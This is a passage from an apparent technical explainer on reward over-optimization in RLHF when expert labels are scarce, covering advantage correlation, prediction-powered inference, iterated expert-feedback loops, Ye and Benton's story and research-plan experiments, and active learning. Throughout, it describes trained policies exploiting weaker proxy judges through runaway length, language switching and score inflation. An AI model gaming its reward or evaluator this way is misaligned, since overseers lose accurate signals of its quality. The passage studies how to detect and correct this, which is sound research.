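Some rough arithmetic shows why it takes so many. Suppose the true correlation averages 0.4 but varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.3. Estimating the correlation for one prompt from 16 rollouts gives a standard error of about 0.22. Averaging over 50 prompts gives a 95% interval of about ±0.10. With only six prompts, or 96 labels, the interval is about ±0.30. In Ye and Benton's experiments, grading prompts written by the same method differed by around 0.1, so 100 labels would be too few to choose between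 them reliably. Testing two grading prompts on the same rollouts helps, because their estimates share some of the noise.

The same set of expert labels can test any number of proxies. Ye and Benton tried 20 grading prompts at a time on the same expert scores and combined the best three, which took more computing but no more expert time. The top prompt's measured correlation is likely to be too high, because it may have scored best partly by luck. If 20 prompts were equally good and their measurements had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would look about 0.09 better than it was. Measuring its real correlation requires labels that weren't used to choose it.

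### Why a positive correlation can precede a fall

The correlation describes the proxy on the policy's current outputs. Ye and Benton found that it declines during training, and faster for proxies that are easier to exploit. In some later stages of training, the expert reward fell even though the correlation was still positive.

The starting correlation also did not reveal differences that mattered later. Ye and Benton compared proxies trained on outputs from different stages of an earlier run. The proxies had similar correlations with the expert on outputs close to the original policy's, but after several hundred steps of fresh training, those trained on later outputs agreed with the expert consistently better. Correlation was also unreliable for comparing different kinds of proxy. Judges with graded examples in their prompts could reach high correlations, yet the policy over-optimized against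 them sooner than against judges with rubrics. Ye and Benton therefore recommend using correlation to choose between proxies only when they are built in similar ways.

They also added up the predicted gains over a run and compared the total with what happened. The first-order estimates were too optimistic, and mostly predicted improvement even while the expert reward was falling. A more exact version calculates which direction of change in the model's weights would raise the expert reward, and compares this with the change that training made. At about step 560 of one run, it predicted a fall, but a much smaller one than occurred.

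Ye and Benton suggest that quality improves gradually but can collapse suddenly through incoherence, invented facts or runaway length. An average could miss the start of a collapse if the fault is still rare. Suppose one output in 1,000 has a fault that earns a proxy advantage of +15 and an expert advantage of −40. Such outputs contribute −0.6 to the average product, which would hardly show next to the 75 in the example. But with η at 0.001, they become 1.5% more probable at every step. If nothing else changed, they would make up a tenth of all outputs after about 310 steps and contribute about −60.

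### Estimating how good the policy has become

The developer therefore has to measure the policy itself from time to time. The simplest way is to have an expert score a random sample of its outputs and average the scores. If expert scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the average of 100 has a standard error of 15/√100, or 1.5 points. A judge model could score 10,000 outputs and make the random error tiny, but its average would include any bias the judge has.

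*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, combines the two. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for sciences in which a machine-learning system can predict measurements that are expensive to make. Applied to a policy, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores a large number *N* of the policy's outputs.
2. An expert scores a small random sample of *n* outputs, which the judge also scores.
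3. The developer subtracts the judge's average excess over the expert on the small sample from its average on the large one.

If *f* is the judge's score and *Y* the expert's, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(f_j - Y_j\right) \qquad \text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}}$$

Suppose the judge gives 10,000 stories an average score of 78, and on the 100 that the expert also read, its scores average 9 points higher than hers. Subtracting 9 from 78 gives an estimate of 69 for the average she would give all 10,000. This estimate is right on average however biased the judge is, because the same bias is in both the 78 and the 9 and cancels in the subtraction.

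What remains is random error. If both sets of scores have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.8, the differences between them have a variance of 225 + 225 − 2 × 0.8 × 225, which is 90. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{90}{100}+\frac{225}{10{,}000}} \approx 0.96$$

compared with 1.5 from the expert labels alone. To do as well without the judge, the expert would have to read about 244 stories instead of 100. More judge scores would add almost nothing, since even an unlimited number would only bring the error down to 0.95.

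When the proxy is used to estimate the policy's average quality, the correlation that matters is the one across all outputs and prompts. How well a proxy works for this estimate is little evidence of how well it works as a training reward, and vice versa. A proxy like the one in the shipwreck example, with a pooled correlation of 0.97, would be excellent for the estimate but harmful as a reward.

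### How good the judge has to be

With a weaker judge, PPI can do worse than ignoring the judge altogether, because the correction adds more noise than the large sample removes. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, deal with this by giving the judge's scores a weight λ:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} Y_j + \lambda\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f_j\right) \qquad \lambda^* = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Y,f)}{\left(1+\frac{n}{N}\right)\mathrm{Var}(f)}$$

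A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the expert's average alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight. The best weight, λ*, is about 0.79 in the example and lowers the standard error a little further, to 0.91.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for the number of expert labels that the combination is worth, where *N* is the total number of outputs:

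$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2\left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

The table applies these formulas to 100 expert labels and 10,000 judge scores, again with standard deviations of 15. The expert labels alone have a standard error of 1.50.

| Correlation between judge and expert | Standard error, ordinary PPI | Standard error, best weight | Equivalent expert labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
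| 0.2 | 1.90 | 1.47 | 104 |
| 0.4 | 1.65 | 1.38 | 119 |
| 0.6 | 1.35 | 1.20 | 155 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 273 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 505 |

Arawjo concludes from simulations that a judge is worth using when the squared correlation is at least 0.4 (a correlation of about 0.63) and too poor to use when the squared correlation is below 0.2. He also recommends at least 30 expert labels for each condition being compared.

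The developer normally has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels, which introduces an error of its own. The original paper on PPI++ promised results that always improve on the expert labels alone, but Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that this holds only when labels are plentiful. With *n* labels and normally distributed scores, the method beats the expert's average only if the correlation exceeds

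$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-2}}$$

The threshold is 0.10 for 100 labels and 0.19 for 30, so a reasonable judge easily exceeds it. A more practical problem is that using the same labels to choose the weight and to calculate the interval makes the interval too narrow. To avoid this, one can choose the weight on one half of the labels and make the estimate with the other, then swap the halves and average the two estimates. However, this raises the threshold for 30 labels to 0.28.

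Arawjo advises combining human and judge scores only where human raters would agree substantially with one another, and otherwise having people label everything. The safety researchers in TASTE agreed barely more often than chance before discussion, so research plans would probably fail this condition, but people can't label everything in a training run. PPI can still estimate the average score a given group of experts would award, but the judge will save fewer labels because it can't predict the noise in their scores.

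### Why the labels must be fresh

PPI assumes that the outputs the expert scores come from the same source as those only the judge scores. Expert labels from earlier in training break this assumption, because the policy has since moved toward outputs that the judge overrates. Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen with a weak judge, which wrongly gave credit more often as training went on.

Old labels can do more damage than no correction. Suppose the judge only passes or fails each story. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the judge's pass rate *p* with two figures from expert labels, the share of good outputs it passes (*q*₁) and the share of bad outputs it fails (*q*₀):

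$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}$$

Suppose half the stories are good, and the judge passes 90% of the good ones (*q*₁ = 0.9) and fails 60% of the bad ones (*q*₀ = 0.6). It passes 65% of all stories, and the formula correctly returns 50%. Now suppose the policy learns to make bad stories look better, so that *q*₀ falls to 0.4 while half the stories are still good. The pass rate rises by 10 points to 75%, but the formula, still using the old error rates, rises by 20 points to 70%. It doubles the false gain because it divides by *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, which is 0.5 here. A worse judge makes this denominator smaller and the error larger.

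*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but both judge models were much better at spotting Qwen's mistakes than Gemma's, so their raw verdicts put Gemma about 12 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of labels widened the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with one judge and 22 with the other, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. No correction is fully reliable when the judge is this poor. Even PPI++ with separate labels for each model, which correctly put Gemma ahead, estimated the lead at about 14 points, and most of its intervals missed the true value.

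The judge's error rates are likely to change between two checkpoints of one policy, even though the checkpoints are usually more alike than Gemma and Qwen. Replacing the judge requires fewer new expert labels than replacing the policy, because the new judge can score the outputs the expert has already labelled.

Fresh expert labels keep the estimate unbiased even when the policy has thoroughly exploited the judge, but the judge then adds less precision. If over-optimization lowers the judge's correlation with the experts from 0.8 to 0.4, 100 expert labels combined with the judge's scores give the precision of 119 expert labels alone, instead of 273. Evaluating with a different judge from the one used in training should reduce this loss, provided the two don't share the same weaknesses.

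### Why the labels must be random and separate

The expert's sample also has to be random. Suppose she reads only the stories the judge scored highest. The judge probably overrates those more than usual, perhaps by 12 points instead of 9. The correction is then 3 points too large, and the policy looks worse than it is. Labels that a developer picked to train the proxy, such as those on its hardest cases, have the same defect when used for evaluation.

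Labels used to build the judge must stay out of the correction for another reason. A judge fine-tuned on 100 graded stories may have nearly memorized their scores. It might overrate those stories by 1 point and new ones by 9, so a correction based on the training stories would put the policy at 77 instead of 69. Arawjo applies this rule even to informal adjustments, such as looking at a few disagreements and rewording the judge's prompt.

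Small changes to a judge's prompt can greatly change the accuracy it reports. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and varied only the balance of "yes" and "no" among the judge's graded examples. A surplus of "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another, while an equal surplus of "no" examples left the judge close to human opinion. Balancing the examples removed the inflation but did not make the individual verdicts reliable.

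Splitting 200 labels evenly leaves 100 for training the judge and 100 for the correction, which may be too few for either. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) instead divides the labels into parts and trains several versions of the predictor, each on all the parts but one. It then measures each version's error on the part left out of its training, so every label serves both purposes without testing a predictor on its own training data. In the paper's experiments, this gave narrower and more stable intervals than using half the labels for training. For a judge model, it requires several rounds of fine-tuning, which take computing time but no expert time.

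Removing a judge's apparent bias, such as a preference for length, still requires expert labels, because without them we can't tell whether the preference is a bias or part of the expert's taste. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that the correction can make the judge worse. On a set of summaries, human raters also gave higher scores to longer ones, and removing the judge's preference for length reduced its success at finding the best summaries from 0.52 to 0.43.

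### Telling two checkpoints apart

A developer often wants to know whether the policy has improved since the last checkpoint. Comparing large numbers of raw judge scores can make the judge's bias look like real improvement. Suppose the judge gives longer stories 2 extra points that the expert would not, and the policy has learned to write longer stories without getting better. With 10,000 judge scores per checkpoint, the standard error of the difference is about 0.2 points, so the false gain would look highly statistically significant.

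In Arawjo's simulations, tests on uncorrected judge scores often found differences where there were none, even when the judge and expert agreed closely. For ratings on a short scale, the risk was greatest when agreement was between 0.8 and 0.9, a range researchers usually call "almost perfect", probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise to hide its bias. Tests that used PPI kept the false positive rate close to the intended 5%, as long as the expert labels were a random sample. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) takes a similar approach for pass-or-fail judges. It estimates the judge's error rates from a small labelled sample and uses them in a test that controls false positives.

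Comparing corrected scores from two checkpoints takes more labels than estimating the score of one, because both checkpoints contribute error. Ye and Benton used 100 expert scores for each check on whether the policy had started to get worse. If scores have a standard deviation of 15, the difference between two such averages has a standard error of 2.1 points. A real fall of 3 points, a sixth of the performance gap in their research-plan setting, would reach statistical significance less than a third of the time. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 390 expert labels per checkpoint, or about 145 with a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the experts' scores. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints would reduce these numbers, because some prompts produce better stories than others at every stage.

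Measuring advantage correlation requires several rollouts per prompt, but for a fixed number of labels, the policy's average quality is measured most precisely with one rollout on each of many prompts. If 30% of the variance in expert scores comes from the prompt, 960 scores collected to test the proxy, with 16 rollouts on each of 60 prompts, estimate the policy's average on new prompts about as precisely as 175 scores on 175 different prompts.

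## Alternating between training and fresh expert feedback

When expert scores show that a policy has stopped improving, the developer can keep the best checkpoint and end the run. She can also ask the expert about the outputs the policy is writing now, use the answers to correct the proxy, and carry on training. Repeating this makes a loop:

1. Build a proxy from expert labels on the untrained policy's outputs.
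2. Train the policy against the proxy for a fixed number of steps.
3. Have the expert score a small random sample of the policy's current outputs.
4. If the scores have not fallen, return to step 2.
5. If they have fallen, collect the expert's feedback on current outputs, update the proxy with it, and return to step 2.

Some versions skip the check and update the proxy on a fixed schedule.

### Why feedback on old outputs goes stale

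Suppose 1% of the untrained policy's stories end with the hero waking from a dream. An expert who dislikes these endings will see about two of them in 200 stories, too few to train the proxy to score them low. If the proxy overrates them, training the policy on its scores makes them more common. Once 60% of stories end this way, about 120 of the next 200 she labels will have the ending. Training the policy therefore produces many examples of the proxy's error, so the second batch of labels can correct it.

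The first 200 labels are still accurate, but they describe stories that the policy now rarely writes. They are still worth keeping, because a proxy trained only on the second batch might stop penalizing the faults of the early stories, and those faults could return in the policy's stories.

### Earlier versions of the loop

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) traces this approach to work by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, which showed the importance of improving the reward model while the policy trains. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied it to language models. The researchers retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time from scratch on all the labels collected so far. They gathered labels fastest at the start and had three-quarters of the planned labels halfway through training. Fresh labels mattered for summarization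 but not for simpler tasks that only changed the style of a text.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) named the method "iterated online RLHF". It argued that a reward model is least reliable on very good answers, because its training data contains few of them, and that an improved policy can supply more. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to ones trained on a fixed set of comparisons. According to *RLHF Workflow* (2024), both the Claude and the Llama 2 projects used this method with good results.

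Crowdworkers are far easier to hire than specialists, so these projects could collect labels in bulk. *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning* (2024) strictly limits the number of expert queries. With GPT-4 as the expert, it uses these queries to train a judge model that then labels a much larger pool of data.

### How much repeated rounds can gain

In theory, the gain could be very large. Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to *k* rounds, each with a new reward model. If the rounds divide the total distance *d* equally and the coefficients α and β stay the same, the expert reward is

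$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

With the invented coefficients used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, the reward from one round peaks at 1.79. Four rounds that each stop at their peak reach 7.16, under the formula's assumption that every round gains as much as the first. Gao and colleagues expected this assumption to fail once the rounds became very short. They also noted that fresh labels don't reduce the part of the error already included in α, such as random noise in the proxy's scores.

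The assumption of equal gains looks too optimistic. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They trained a small policy with 410 million parameters and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added preferences on 1,000 instructions. Over-optimization became milder with each round but never fully disappeared, and gains shrank after the third round for most versions of the method.

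Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of carrying information from one round to the next. Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample. Part of the advantage may come from the larger amount of data, but a developer who has already paid for the labels benefits either way. They also varied the policy's starting point. Restarting from the original policy each round was reliable but restrictive. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from existing over-optimization.

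### Training with a model as the expert

The most direct test of the loop under scarce expertise is the one by Ye and Benton, published in May 2026. They worked in two settings:

- **Stories.** Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote stories of about 1,000 words on topics of one to five words. Claude Opus 4.1 played the expert. There were 500 training prompts.
- **Experiment plans.** Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for alignment research and planned the best first experiment, which one full-time researcher had to be able to finish in about a week. Claude Opus 4.5 played the expert. There were about 300 training proposals, which came from two research fellowships.

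In both settings, the expert wrote a detailed critique and then gave a score from 0 to 100. For the plans, a score of 50 meant the quality expected of a median alignment researcher. The proxy judge was built from the same model as the policy, so it was much weaker than the expert.

Training directly on the expert's scores set the full performance gap, which was 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Ye and Benton then measured how much of the gap a developer could close without the loop. They gave the judge the expert's grading instructions, trained the policy against the judge's scores, and kept the last checkpoint before the expert reward fell. Training against this unaided proxy recovered 8% of the gap for stories (about 3 points) and 39% for plans (about 7 points). They also tried *prompt optimization*, which uses expert feedback to rewrite the policy's instructions without changing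 its weights. With hundreds to thousands of labels, it recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for plans.

| Method | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimization | 0% | 25% |
| Unaided proxy | 8% | 39% |
| Judge with updated rubrics | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer labels than direct training | About 35%, with 30 times fewer labels |
| Judge with graded examples for each prompt | About 35%, with some 5,000 labels | No improvement |
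| Judge fine-tuned on smaller batches of critiques | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer labels | 100% |
| Judge fine-tuned on larger batches of critiques | 100%, with 3 times fewer labels | 100% |

For plans, Ye and Benton put the saving from fine-tuning at 10 times.

### Updating the judge's instructions

A version of the loop that uses fewer resources keeps the judge's weights fixed. The expert model receives ten outputs, along with its own critiques and the weaker judge's attempts to grade them, and writes a rubric meant to cover what the judge overlooks. This replaces a rubric written by a human expert. Ye and Benton generated 20 rubrics this way for stories and 10 for plans. They kept the three with the highest advantage correlation and averaged their scores.

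Training then ran for 50 steps at a time, and the expert graded 100 outputs after each run. If the scores had fallen by less than one standard deviation, training continued with the same rubrics. Otherwise, the developers made new ones. If that threshold refers to the uncertainty in the comparison, about one check in six would lead to new rubrics even when the policy had not changed. Ye and Benton accepted frequent checks because they found over-optimization hard to reverse.

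For stories, the rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap over four rounds, using about 3,000 expert labels. Nearly all of that gain came before or just after the first update. The judge began to give almost every story close to full marks, which left hardly any differences in score to train on. By step 350, new rubrics based on fresh feedback usually agreed with the expert less well than the original rubrics had at the start. Ye and Benton interpret this to mean that after a policy has trained against a judge, changing the judge's instructions is no longer enough to correct its scoring.

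For plans, three rounds of rubrics recovered about 35% of the gap, slightly less than the 39% recovered by the unaided proxy, so the expert labels used for the rubrics brought no improvement. The unaided judge was already much better at grading plans than Qwen was at grading stories, and Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance.

Putting five graded examples in the judge's prompt helped even less, because the policy over-optimized sooner. The only exception was a version for stories that gave the judge two graded examples for each of the 500 prompts. It recovered about 35% of the gap before the expert reward levelled off. At step 700, the reward fell sharply because the stories became extremely long and switched between languages.

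### Training the judge on fresh critiques

The more resource-intensive version fine-tunes the judge. The judge first trains on a large batch of expert critiques of the original policy's outputs. At fixed intervals, the expert critiques a new batch of outputs from the current policy, the judge trains on these critiques as well, and the policy resumes training from where it was. Ye and Benton could use a fixed schedule because the fine-tuned judges were harder to exploit, and reasonable changes to the interval made little difference.

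| Schedule | First batch | Each update | Training steps between updates | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 10,000 | 800 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 4,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 500 | About 80% |
| Plans, heavy | 6,000 | 3,000 | 250 | 100% |
| Plans, light | 3,000 | 1,500 | 250 | 100% |

The first batch has to be large because fine-tuning the story judge on a small number of critiques reduced its agreement with the expert. Agreement rose above its starting level only with more critiques and repeated passes through them. The ultra-light schedule used nine passes, while the others used three.

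The light schedule used three times as many labels as the ultra-light schedule, with no visible difference in results. Ye and Benton attribute the shortfall in both to unstable training in later rounds, which they think better settings might have prevented. If they are right, the ultra-light schedule might recover more than 80% with the same labels. The heavy schedule differed in its interval as well as its batches, so its success does not show that 50,000 labels are necessary.

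To test how much of the improvement on stories came from repeating the loop rather than from a good first batch, Ye and Benton started again from the original policy with judges saved at different stages of an earlier run. Judges from the second and third iterations recovered the full gap, but a judge that had seen only the original policy's stories did not. The later judges had also seen more critiques in total, so their advantage may come partly from quantity. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, offer cleaner evidence because they compared methods after the same number of labels. Policies trained with labels on their own current outputs did much better than those trained with labels on the original model's outputs.

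The case for repetition is weaker in the plan setting, where over-optimization was more sudden and further rounds of fine-tuning often did not improve the judge's agreement with the expert. The first 3,000 critiques may have produced most of the improvement.

Restarting takes more computing power but no expert time, and it avoids inheriting damage from a run that went wrong. A developer whose policy has over-optimized could have the expert critique the spoiled outputs, which show what the judge gets wrong, and then resume training from an earlier checkpoint with the corrected judge. But the survey of RLHF cites a 2022 finding by McKinney and colleagues that a reward model trained alongside one policy may not work for an entirely new one. Ye and Benton's judges had at least been exposed to outputs from the same starting model on the same prompts, which may be why they transferred so well.

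### Written feedback and bare scores

To test whether the critiques mattered, Ye and Benton trained another story judge on the expert's scores alone. They gave it as much data as the heavy schedule and had it predict a single number instead of writing text. The policy over-optimized against this judge within 200 steps in every round. Fresh scores restored the judge's agreement with the expert each time, but the policy soon exploited the judge again. A judge trained on far fewer full critiques, under the ultra-light schedule, supported a recovery of about 80%.

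They also tried leaving out the scores and keeping the critiques. For this they used *context distillation*, which trains a model to do without a hint what it previously did with one:

1. The judge reads a story together with the expert's critique, and writes its own assessment and score.
2. The developer discards any assessment that mentions the critique.
3. The judge trains on the remaining assessments, now with only the story in its prompt.

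The judge learns from text in its own style, so the training disturbs it less. One critique can also produce several assessments, and Ye and Benton used up to three. With the same number of expert labels as the ultra-light schedule, this method recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as training on the expert's exact words. Including the expert's score in the hint made no difference, so an expert who dislikes giving numbers could write only comments.

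However, the scores-only judge may have failed because its labels contained less information or because it had to grade without writing anything first. A judge that reasons about a story before scoring it may be harder to fool, whatever it learned from. To separate these explanations, one could train a third judge that writes its own assessment but learns only from the expert's scores. The same procedure would work, with the judge shown the score but not the critique.

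Asghari and colleagues' results also show that a judge that outputs only a number can support a long training run. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, and their reward model learned only which of two responses a simulated person preferred. They updated the reward model after every 64 choices, whereas Ye and Benton kept theirs fixed for hundreds of steps, which gave the policy time to exploit it. Another important difference is that the simulated person was itself a reward model, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro. It made its choices using the same Bradley-Terry formula that the learner assumed, which real experts would not do. Together, the studies suggest that bare preferences can work if the reward model is updated often enough, and that critiques matter more when updates are rare.

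### How often to update

Training has to pause for the expert's feedback each time the proxy changes. Asghari and colleagues' complete method, which also selected the pairs to show, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match a policy trained on 200,000 choices collected in advance. Their projection of a thousandfold reduction at a million choices extends the fitted curves far past the data. The measured reduction requires about 300 updates, each using 64 pairs. If an expert needs 10 minutes to read each response, as in the earlier estimate, 64 pairs take her 21 hours, so nearly all the training time would be spent waiting for her.

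They also tested an intermediate schedule, collecting 25,600 choices with one policy before retraining both models from scratch. Shorter intervals improve the results but require more retraining, so they preferred to make small adjustments after each batch.

Asghari and colleagues found that earlier methods of constant updating improved for a while and then collapsed. Slowing the training or going back to an earlier checkpoint limited the damage but reduced performance somewhat. They prevented the collapse in their experiments by adding a small positive number to the training signal for each response. If the reward model gives the first response in a pair a 60% chance of winning, the usual signals are +0.1 for the first and −0.1 for the second. Adding 0.02 changes them to +0.12 and −0.08, so training encourages the better response slightly more than it discourages the worse one.

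Labels from human experts are easier to organise in a few large batches than in hundreds of small ones. Ye and Benton's fine-tuning runs stopped for new labels only every 250 to 800 steps. Several experts could work through a batch at the same time, and a break of a week or two between rounds would only delay training.

### Where the labels go

A budget of expert labels has to cover building the proxy, choosing between versions of it, and checking the policy. One round of the rubric method for stories, if training continues for 300 steps before the expert reward falls, costs:

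| Purpose | Expert labels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Building: ten stories shown to the rubric writer | 10 | 0.7% |
| Choosing: 16 stories on each of 50 prompts, to compare rubrics | 800 | 57% |
| Checking: 100 stories after every 50 steps | 600 | 43% |
| Total | 1,410 | |

Four such rounds would take 5,640 labels, but Ye and Benton used only about 3,000 because later rounds could be shorter and could reuse earlier labels from a shared store. They confirm that most of the labels went to choosing and checking. Very few went to the ten stories from which the judge learned something new.

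Fine-tuning reverses the proportions. The ultra-light schedule uses 7,500 labels, all to train the judge: 3,000 in the first batch and 4,500 across three updates. The heavy schedule uses 50,000 with three updates. These totals fit the reported savings. If 3,000 labels are a fiftieth of what direct training needed, then direct training needed about 150,000, so 7,500 is a twentieth of that and 50,000 is a third.

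| Run for stories | Labels | One expert's time at 10 minutes each | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Updated rubrics | 3,000 | 3 months | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning, ultra-light | 7,500 | 7½ months | About 80% |
| Fine-tuning, heavy | 50,000 | A little over 4 years | 100% |
| Direct training | 150,000 | 12½ years | 100% by definition |

A developer with human experts would need more labels than these totals include. She would have to check whether the policy was improving, even on a fixed schedule, since the lighter runs became unstable. Checking 100 outputs at each of four points would add only 400 labels to the ultra-light schedule, but checking 100 every 50 steps over 2,000 steps would add 4,000. She would also have to settle the batch sizes, intervals and training settings in advance or use more labels on trial runs. Ye and Benton could try several schedules because they used a model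 as the expert.

With a few months of work from a single expert, the evidence supports recovering about a third of the gap for stories. Fine-tuning gives much better results but needs a small team or a longer project. Even that takes much less expert time than direct training, which would keep a dozen specialists grading full-time for about a year. For plans, the most sensible choice may be to train against the unaided judge and use the labels to decide when to stop, unless the developer can collect the thousands of critiques that fine-tuning requires.

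### Would it work with human experts?

Using a model as the expert made the experiment possible, but it probably also made the problem easier. The story judge started with the expert's grading instructions, which described much of the expert's taste, including its dislike of clichés and explicit philosophical musings and its preference for judging execution over theme. Human experts' taste does not come written down, and when Lin and colleagues asked experts to state their criteria, the statements often made a model's predictions worse.

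The critiques may also be more useful than a person's. A language model writes its critique first and then scores the plan with the critique in its context, so the critique is likely to predict the score. A person may form an impression within a page and look for reasons afterwards, in which case a judge that learned to imitate her reasons would reproduce her scores less accurately. Opus could also write a long report on each of several thousand plans, whereas a researcher might write only two lines on her fortieth plan of the week.

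In the plan setting, the expert, the judge and the policy were all Claude models. They may have learned similar ideas of what a good plan looks like, which would help explain why the unaided judge recovered 39% of the gap. Ye and Benton attribute the judge's strength to Haiku being more capable than Qwen, and the experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations. Without a shared background, a model might start further from a human specialist's judgments and need more labels.

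It is also uncertain whether the trained policy writes better plans by human standards. When Baig and colleagues tested models' ability to predict safety researchers' preferences in TASTE, Opus 4.5, the stand-in expert, was right 54% of the time and Haiku 4.5, the model it had supervised, 56%, against an estimated 77% for other researchers. On 92 pairs, neither model's score is distinguishable from chance. If Opus 4.5 judges plans as poorly, Ye and Benton have shown that the loop can train a policy to match a judge's preferences, but not that this makes the plans better.

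TASTE is an imperfect test of this. Its readers judged whether a research direction was worth pursuing from proposals of about 250 words. Ye and Benton's plans were four times as long, and each developed a proposal that a researcher had already written. It is easier to judge whether a plan names its datasets, has suitable controls and fits into a week than whether an idea is important. Opus 4.5 also had up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning for each plan, compared with 10,000 for each answer in TASTE. It may therefore have been a better judge of plans than its TASTE score suggests, but finding out would require human readers. Researchers could compare 100 pairs of plans from before and after training, without knowing which was which, in about 33 hours at 10 minutes per plan. That would be enough to detect a preference of roughly 64 to 36.

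Another problem is that the same expert, Opus 4.1, supplied both the training labels and the final scores. If Opus overrates a certain kind of ending, direct training will exploit that bias, and part of the 39-point gain will come from inflated scores. A loop that recovers 100% of the gap may then have recovered some of that inflation too. Grading the final stories with a different model would reveal biases that the two models don't share.

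The size of the gap also depended partly on judgement, because Ye and Benton chose by hand where to stop direct training. A method that recovered 80% of the gap for stories gained about 31 points. If a better-tuned run of direct training had gained 50 points, the same 31 points would be 62% of the gap. The methods would still rank in the same order, but the claim to have recovered the whole gap would no longer hold.

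Chance is more of a concern for the details than for the main result. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice, and runs that differ only in their random seed could over-optimize at quite different points. The difference between 8% and 80% for stories is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 35% and 39% for plans could be, so the rubrics may have been as good as the unaided judge or slightly better. In both settings, the texts are also only about 1,000 words long and the expert can read them in full, which is the easiest case for written feedback.

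These results don't seem to have been independently replicated yet. The wider claim that fresh feedback helps is better supported, since it has held for crowdworkers, simulated people and stand-in experts, with different models and methods. Only the crowdworkers were human, and the project that used them could afford to collect labels on a large scale. It remains an open question how many labels a loop needs when the expert is a specialist who has her own taste and limited patience, and who often changes her mind.

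## Choosing which outputs the experts see

In each round of the training loop, the policy can write thousands of outputs, but the expert has time to grade perhaps a hundred. Picking the hundred at random is simplest, but the proxy already scores many outputs much as the expert would, so her grades on those improve it little. *Active learning* tries to reduce the number of grades needed by sending the expert the outputs whose grades would improve the proxy most. Some researchers report reductions of more than 90% and others report none. Part of the difference comes from how they used the outputs the expert never saw.

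### How the rules pick outputs

Random selection needs no computation. Ye and Benton compared it with two rules that first calculate a number for every candidate. For *max-variance selection*, the proxy grades each output *s* ten times. If *G*(*s*) is the set of grades, the expert reads the outputs with the highest

$$\frac{\text{stdev}(G(s))}{\text{mean}(G(s))}$$

This takes no expert labels, but ranking 1,000 outputs takes 10,000 proxy grades. Dividing by the mean also makes the rule favor outputs with low proxy grades. If the grades for two stories both have a standard deviation of 5 points but average 40 for one and 80 for the other, the ratios are 0.125 and 0.0625, and the expert reads the story with the lower average. This bias is unhelpful because over-optimization comes from outputs that the proxy scores too high.

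*Max-disagreement selection* ranks outputs by the difference between their proxy and expert advantages:

$$\left|A_{\text{pr}}(s)-A_{\text{exp}}(s)\right|$$

This rule finds the proxy's mistakes directly, but only among outputs the expert has already graded. Ranking 100 outputs requires 100 expert labels, even if the developer uses only ten of them. The rule makes sense when the proxy can't use every label, such as when the judge's prompt has room for only a few graded examples.

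A judge that makes the same mistake every time shows no variance, so repeated grading won't reveal the mistake. An *ensemble*, a set of models that learn from the same labels but start from different random weights, may do better. Its members tend to agree where the labels settle the question and to differ where they don't. Asghari and colleagues attached 100 small networks to their reward model, which added well under 5% to its size. The policy wrote 16 responses to each prompt, which makes 120 possible pairs. Each network *z* predicted the probability that a person would choose response *y* over *y*′, and the program asked about the pair on which the predictions varied most:

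$$\arg\max_{y,\,y'}\ \mathrm{Var}_z\left[p_z(y \succ y' \mid x)\right]$$

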